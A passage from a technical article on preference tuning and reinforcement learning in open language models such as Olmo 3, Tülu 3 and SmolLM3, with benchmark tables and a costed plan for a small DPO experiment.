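In the last training stage of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the model writes responses, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert's team named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in Tülu 3, where a program checked mathematics answers and whether responses followed exact instructions. Olmo 3 adds programming problems, which are checked with tests, and general chat. No program can check general chat, so Qwen 3 32B scores each chat response between 0 and 1. Olmo 3 therefore uses a judge's preferences twice, first in the pairs and then in these scores.

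The table follows the two 7-billion-parameter models through the three stages. PopQA asks for facts about little-known people and things.

| Test | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Think: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
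| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |

In the Instruct model, preference tuning doubled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. In the Think model, preference tuning mainly helped with programming and competition mathematics, but made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning then helped most with those instructions, presumably because a program can check whether the model followed them.

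Some of the Instruct model's 14.5-point gain on MATH may not be new ability. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which scores 94.4 when it can reason at length. DPO may have restored some of the ability that the model stopped using when it was trained to give short answers.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the Think model needed DPO. On a ten-benchmark average, the SFT model scored 70.1. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order of DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone could easily change.

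DPO may help partly by giving reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. A problem is no use in reinforcement learning if every attempt at it gets the same score, just as it is no use when a model writes its own preference pairs, and Olmo 3's method discards such problems. On AIME, the DPO model solved more problems at least once than the SFT model did, even with 32 attempts at each.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing, because the model has to keep generating new responses. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, generating them took about 14 times as much computing as the training itself. The original run lasted about 15 days, and faster software later cut this to six. Preference pairs only have to be generated once, and other developers can reuse them.

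### What papers leave out

Geng and Lambert's slides describe several problems the team had when applying delta learning to Olmo 3. At one point, models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, probably because models from those families wrote much of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues don't discuss the episode, but they describe the filter that removes other models' names from SFT data and chosen responses.

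Leaving the names in the rejected responses probably helps. Once the filter has removed the name from the chosen responses, it appears only in rejected ones, so training discourages the model from using it. Without the filter, if Qwen models name themselves equally often in chosen and rejected responses, training on the pairs would not have this effect.

Some versions of the model scored better on tests of hallucination (invented facts) but seemed to invent more when people used them. Geng and Lambert trace this to length bias. They give no figures and don't name the tests, but a longer response can score better on some tests while containing more false claims. Olmo 3's version of PopQA, for example, checks whether the right answer appears in the response. A model asked where a minor footballer was born can name three cities and pass if one is correct, even though a user would see two false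 suggestions.

Geng and Lambert also report that the weaker of two SFT models can become much the better one after DPO. They argue that researchers study preference tuning as a separate step, while in real projects it is part of a pipeline that several teams are changing at once. The SFT team's highest-scoring model may therefore be the wrong one to hand over. The slides again include no numbers, but the length-controlled Instruct model is a documented example of a similar reversal one stage later, since it scored lower after DPO but higher after reinforcement learning.

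Testing every candidate through all the later stages would solve this but take far too much compute. The Olmo 3 team compromised by running reinforcement learning on two DPO versions of the Instruct model. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but gave better responses when people tried it.

### SmolLM3, and recipes without DPO

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, released that July, that can answer directly or reason first. For direct answers, the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data. For reasoning, they made new pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Olmo 3 used the same two models.

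They replaced DPO with a variant called anchored preference optimization (APO). During DPO the chosen response can become less probable, as Lambert shows in a training run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. The version of APO used for SmolLM3, APO-zero, scores each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\sigma(\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_w)) - \sigma(\beta\, g_\theta(x,y_l))\big]$$

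As before, $g_\theta$ measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability and when the rejected one loses it, so a drop in the chosen response's probability always adds to the loss. Hugging Face's developers found that APO gave better results than DPO in their own tests.

According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), which summarises a later handbook from the same developers, this stage added 15 to 20 percentage points on tests such as IFEval. In Olmo 3 Think, pairs from the same two Qwen models lowered the IFEval score. The Tülu 3 data could explain the difference, since about a third of its 8B mixture is prompts with exact requirements. But the training formulas and starting models also differ, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

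SmolLM3 also got worse at handling very long texts. Hugging Face mainly blames an earlier stage of reasoning training, but the preference data probably contributed, because it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. The developers restored the lost performance by taking a weighted average of the tuned model's parameters (0.9) and those of an earlier version (0.1).

By 2026, many of the leading open models no longer had a DPO stage. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, compare the published recipes:

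| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | Six rounds of reward modelling, selecting the best samples, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 (2024 and 2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | SFT, reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use |
| MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra (January to June 2026) | SFT, specialist teachers, then distillation into one model |

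In the last row, developers first train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, code and search. The general model then writes its own responses, and the specialist for that area supplies a target probability for every token. This keeps the training on-policy and gives much more detailed feedback than a preference pair.

Timbers notes that most developers still use preferences, now as part of the reward for reinforcement learning. Nvidia still ended the training of Nemotron 3 Super, another of its models, with a traditional RLHF stage, which Timbers says brought large gains. Timbers suspects that some of the move away from preference tuning reflects fashion rather than careful comparisons.

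Lambert's explanation is that DPO mainly removes rough edges left by SFT on other models' writing. In this account, Olmo 3 had them because it learned largely from Qwen and DeepSeek responses, which differ a lot from what its base model would write. A laboratory that makes its SFT data with its own models would have fewer to remove. No one has tested this hypothesis by adding a DPO stage to one of the 2026 recipes. Lambert still expects DPO to be an efficient choice for teams building a pipeline from scratch.

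### What closed laboratories disclose

Companies that keep their models closed publish much less. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists training methods that include human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. It doesn't give the number of preference pairs, which models wrote the responses or how the responses were paired, so outsiders can't compare the data with Tülu 3's or Olmo 3's.

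Most claims about these laboratories' preference data are therefore inferences, even when experts make them. In 2024, Lambert wrote that closed laboratories were known to train extensively on their own models' responses. Lambert thought one reason was legal, since OpenAI's terms of service don't allow competitors to train on GPT-4's output. The argument is reasonable, but Lambert cites no document from any of the laboratories.

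The 2026 discussion is more openly speculative. Lambert guesses that people still supply some preference data but that models supply much more. Timbers suggests that the largest laboratories may not need pairs made with a large and a small model, which would explain why their papers don't mention such pairs. Lambert replies in Interconnects that the laboratories may be using them without disclosing it.

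## How can a small exercise show the effects of source and scale?

Production pipelines and most course exercises don't isolate the effect of the data. A student could come closer to isolating it for under $100 by training the same small model separately on several datasets that differ in as few respects as possible. The plan below is an illustration that nobody has run in this form, and its costs are estimates.

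### One model, 5,000 prompts and five datasets

The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B is convenient to start from because Curci and colleagues have published results for it. Before preference tuning, it solved 52% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on judged data from many writers raised this score by 6.3 points, compared with an average of 0.5 points for data from fixed pairs of writers. Those runs processed 128,000 preference pairs, so the differences will probably be smaller in an exercise that stops after 5,000.

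The student picks 5,000 prompts from the version of UltraFeedback without TruthfulQA questions and makes one pair per prompt in each of five ways:

| Dataset | Who writes the responses | Who ranks them | Which two form the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback as released | A pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | Best against a random other |
| UltraFeedback rescored | The same pool | Reward model | Best against worst of four |
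| Own responses | OLMo 2 1B SFT | Reward model | Best against worst of four |
| Own responses, random labels | OLMo 2 1B SFT | A coin toss | The same two as in the row above |
| Fixed pair | Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | Nobody | The larger model's response is chosen |

The exercise includes the rescored dataset because comparing the released UltraFeedback pairs directly with the model's own responses would change the writers, the judge and the pairing rule all at once. With rescoring, only the writers change. The quality gap may still differ, since four attempts by one model are usually closer in quality than responses from four different models. The student should record the average reward gap in each dataset, and could repeat the comparison on pairs with similar gaps.

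Training on random labels should, in theory, leave the model unchanged, because each response is as likely to be chosen as rejected and the ratio in the frequency formula is therefore 1. In practice, a model can memorise the random labels, and any change in its scores shows the effect of training without information about quality. Lee and colleagues' experiment with right and wrong solutions did not include this control.

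The fixed pair is Geng and colleagues' best combination, which Curci and colleagues never tried.

### Software settings that could spoil the comparison

TRL, a free software library, can run the training. An example in its documentation page for DPO, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, trains Qwen 3 0.6B on UltraFeedback in a few lines of code, and switching datasets means changing one line. The defaults of β = 0.1 and three passes over the data are reasonable here, but three other defaults need attention.

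TRL cuts off any prompt and response that together exceed 1,024 tokens, so a dataset with longer responses will have more of them cut short. The student can limit prompts to 300 tokens and responses to 700. If a prompt still produces an unfinished response in any dataset, the student can replace it in all five so that they continue to share the same prompts.

The default learning rate is $10^{-6}$. Curci and colleagues found that this rate often did serious damage with fixed pairs, which frequently did best at a tenth of that rate. Using one rate for every dataset could therefore make the fixed pair look worse than it is. It is fairer to try the same three rates on each dataset, such as $2 \times 10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and pick the best using problems from GSM8K's training set. The final test then uses different problems.

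TRL sets the random seed to 42 unless the user changes it. It also turns off dropout, a common source of randomness in training, so a new seed mostly changes the order of the pairs. Repeats that use newly sampled responses or a different set of prompts, as well as a new seed, would show more of the variation due to chance.

Stanford's project staff warn that most errors come from badly built datasets. Reading 20 pairs from each file before training is a cheap precaution.

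### Adding HH without changing everything

A student might mix raw HH pairs into UltraFeedback to see whether they help. This changes the prompts, the source of the replies and the judge all at once, and it also makes the dataset larger. If the model gets worse, the cause could be HH's conversations, its 2022 replies or its crowdworkers' labels.

Generating new answers to HH's prompts separates these causes. The next four datasets each have 5,000 pairs and use only first messages from HH's helpfulness data. Each differs from the one above it in one respect.

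| Prompts | Responses | Labels | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two from OLMo 2 1B SFT | Reward model | – |
| HH | Two from OLMo 2 1B SFT | Reward model | Prompts |
| HH | HH's original two replies | Reward model | Writers |
| HH | HH's original two replies | Crowdworkers | Judge |

Each prompt has only two responses because HH's comparisons have only two. Choosing the best and worst of four responses in some rows would change both the source and the quality gap between the paired responses. The datasets in the last two rows differ only in the pairs on which the reward model and the crowdworkers disagree. UltraRM, trained on UltraFeedback alone, disagreed with the workers on about a third of comparisons, so switching between their labels could affect about 1,700 pairs.

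### New prompts or new responses?

The scale test uses the model's own responses, ranked by the reward model, in five sets:

| Unique prompts | Pairs per prompt | Total pairs | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 |

Every run processes 10,000 pairs in total, so a larger dataset doesn't mean longer training. Small sets may give worse results late in training because the model trains on the same pairs ten times. Saving the model several times during each run and comparing the best versions on validation problems reduces this effect.

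The main comparison is between 10,000 prompts with one pair each and 1,000 prompts with ten pairs each. Every pair for a repeated prompt comes from four new responses, whereas the Tülu 3 experiment formed extra pairs from the same four responses. If preferences vary as much between prompts as within them, the earlier formula for clustered samples predicts that, compared with the 1,000-pair set, ten pairs per prompt reduce the variance by 45% and ten times as many prompts reduce it by 90%. If the two sets of 10,000 pairs produce equally good models, either the number of prompts matters less than the formula predicts or the tests are too noisy to detect the difference.

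### What it would cost

If the model writes four 300-token responses to each of 5,000 prompts, it generates 6 million tokens. In *Performance Evaluation of LLM Inference Engines*, Liu tested vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models efficiently. With 16 requests at a time, models with 3 billion parameters generated about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens a second on one A100, a data-centre chip. At that speed, 6 million tokens take 40 to 50 minutes. Modal, which rents out chips by the second, charges $2.69 an hour for an 80-gigabyte A100, so the job would cost about $2. The actual cost should be lower, because OLMo 2 1B is smaller than the models Liu tested and Liu got much higher speeds after removing the 16-request limit.

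Scoring also takes little compute, since a reward model reads a response without writing one. Embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, also read without writing. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), an embedding model with about 8 billion parameters read 29,000 tokens a second on an H100, a newer chip. At that speed, scoring 40,000 responses with their prompts, or about 20 million tokens, takes 11 minutes.

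Training costs more. Each token takes about ten arithmetic operations per parameter: six for ordinary training, two for the reference model and two because TRL recalculates some results to save memory. Suppose a pair has 1,000 tokens, counting the prompt twice. Three passes over 5,000 pairs then come to 15 million tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this requires

$$10 \times (1.5 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^6) = 2.25 \times 10^{17}$$

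operations. An A100 running at about a third of its maximum speed does $10^{14}$ a second and needs 38 minutes. Three learning rates for each of five datasets make 15 runs, and three final runs for each dataset make another 15.

| Job for the five main datasets | Amount | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the model's own responses | 6 million tokens | 40–50 minutes, A100 | $2 |
| Write the fixed pair's responses | 3 million tokens | 20–25 minutes, A100 | $1 |
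| Score 40,000 responses | 20 million tokens read | 11 minutes, H100 | $1 |
| Train 30 models | 450 million tokens | 19 hours, A100 | $50 |
| Write validation and test responses | 12 million tokens | 80–100 minutes, A100 | $4 |
| Judge 12,000 comparisons | 805 for each final model | 2 hours allowed, two H200s | $20 |
| Total | | | $78 |

The judging time is a guess. The judge is Llama 3.3 70B, which Stanford CS336 runs on two chips with more than 80 gigabytes of memory each. Modal charges about $10 an hour for two H200s, and its free monthly credit of $30 would cover more than a third of the total. Other providers can charge much less or much more. In a price comparison last updated in November 2026, Spheron, another rental company, listed H100 prices from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour.

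Three runs on each of the four datasets in the HH comparison would add about $20 for training, if they used the learning rate already chosen for the model's own responses. The 15 scale runs would add about $17, plus $5 or $6 for generating new responses. Judging would cost extra, and failed runs could easily double the bill.

### What to measure

Held-out pair accuracy measures how often training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, using pairs the student has set aside from each dataset. Hugging Face's software reports this figure during training. The figure takes the reference model into account, unlike the validation accuracy in Stanford's CS336 exercise. The student should test every model on every dataset's held-out pairs, since a model that scores well only on pairs from its own dataset may have learned to recognise the writers.

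**Length-controlled win rate.** The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model. A version of Skywork's reward model built on Qwen 3 and a Llama judge meet that condition. AlpacaEval normally compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, but a 1-billion-parameter model would lose nearly every time. Comparing each tuned model with the SFT model gives a baseline of 50%. To correct for length, the student can fit

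$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,d$$

where $p$ is the probability that the tuned model wins and $d$ is how much longer its response is, in standard deviations. The corrected win rate is the prediction at $d = 0$, which is $\sigma(a)$. If $a = 0.12$, $b = 0.8$ and the tuned model's responses are 0.4 standard deviations longer, it wins about 61% of comparisons, but only 53% after the correction. This is simpler than AlpacaEval's own method, which also allows for the difficulty of each prompt.

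**Response length.** The average number of tokens shows whether training made the model wordier, even if the judge didn't reward it.

A program checks the model's final answers to GSM8K's 1,319 test problems for correctness. It should accept any reasonable format, because otherwise a model could raise its score just by learning where to put the answer.

**Predictability from style.** Before training, the student fits a classifier to predict the chosen response only from features such as length, bold text, lists and headings. Curci and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt in the same part of the data, so their classifier wasn't tested on prompts it had been trained on. On random labels, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

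### How much of a difference could be luck?

For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent examples, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Measurement | Result | Examples | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pair accuracy | 60% | 200 | ±6.8 points |
| Held-out pair accuracy | 60% | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| Win rate | 50% | 805 | ±3.5 points |
| GSM8K | 52% | 1,319 | ±2.7 points |

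An accuracy of 60% on 200 pairs is consistent with a true accuracy between 53% and 67%. Generating responses for 1,000 held-out prompts costs less than a dollar, so there is little reason to use only 200.

When two models answer the same GSM8K problems, the student should compare them problem by problem. If exactly one model is right on 20% of the problems, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.8 points if the results are treated as separate samples. Either method could detect the 6-point gain from Curci and colleagues' judged data, but not a 1-point gain.

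These margins cover only the choice of test questions. Retraining the same model with another seed can also change the result, and more test questions don't reduce that variation. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs per dataset, the 95% margin for the difference between two datasets' averages is about 4.5 points, and with five runs it is 2.9. With one run each, the student can't estimate this variation. Three seeds are enough to find large effects, and the student can spend any remaining money on more runs of the two datasets that matter most. The report should include every run, since picking the best seed for each dataset favours whichever one varies most.

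### Telling quality from style

The clearest sign that a model learned quality would be that it gives more correct answers and has a higher length-controlled win rate after training on ranked responses, but not after training on the same responses with random labels. If both kinds of training help equally, the ranking probably didn't cause the improvement.

If only the win rate rises, the student can use a program to remove bold text, headings and list markers from both models' responses and have the judge compare them again. A drop in the win rate from 60% to 50% would mean most of the gain came from formatting. If it stays near 60%, it could still reflect a preference for tone or a familiar way of writing, so the student should also read some of the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

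Held-out pairs can also be used to test whether a model has learned more than style. Suppose the style classifier picks the chosen response in 80% of 1,000 fixed pairs and the rejected response in the other 200. A model that has learned only style will get most of those 200 wrong, while one that has learned about quality should get more than half right. With 200 pairs, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so 40% or 60% would be informative but 53% wouldn't.

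A model trained on data from the fixed pair might rank its own held-out pairs almost perfectly but solve no more GSM8K problems and do poorly on the other datasets' pairs. That would support Curci and colleagues' explanation that the model learns to tell the two writers apart. If it instead solves more problems and ranks most of the style-opposed pairs correctly, Curci and colleagues' negative results may depend on the writers they chose.

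### Would a larger model give the same answer?

Curci and colleagues tuned six finished chat models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to compare judged data with responses from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B. The judged data gave better results for every model, but its lead ranged from 1.0 to 4.1 points and didn't shrink or grow steadily with model size. The size of the difference in one small model is therefore a poor guide to its size in other models.

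The direction of an effect can even change with model size. Geng and colleagues' fixed pair did as well as judged data on SFT models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model may also write more correct answers to learn from. If the fixed pair fails on OLMo 2 1B, the next useful experiment is to train the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model on the same pairs. Each run would take roughly five times as much computing, so a student could start with just the fixed pair and the rescored UltraFeedback data.
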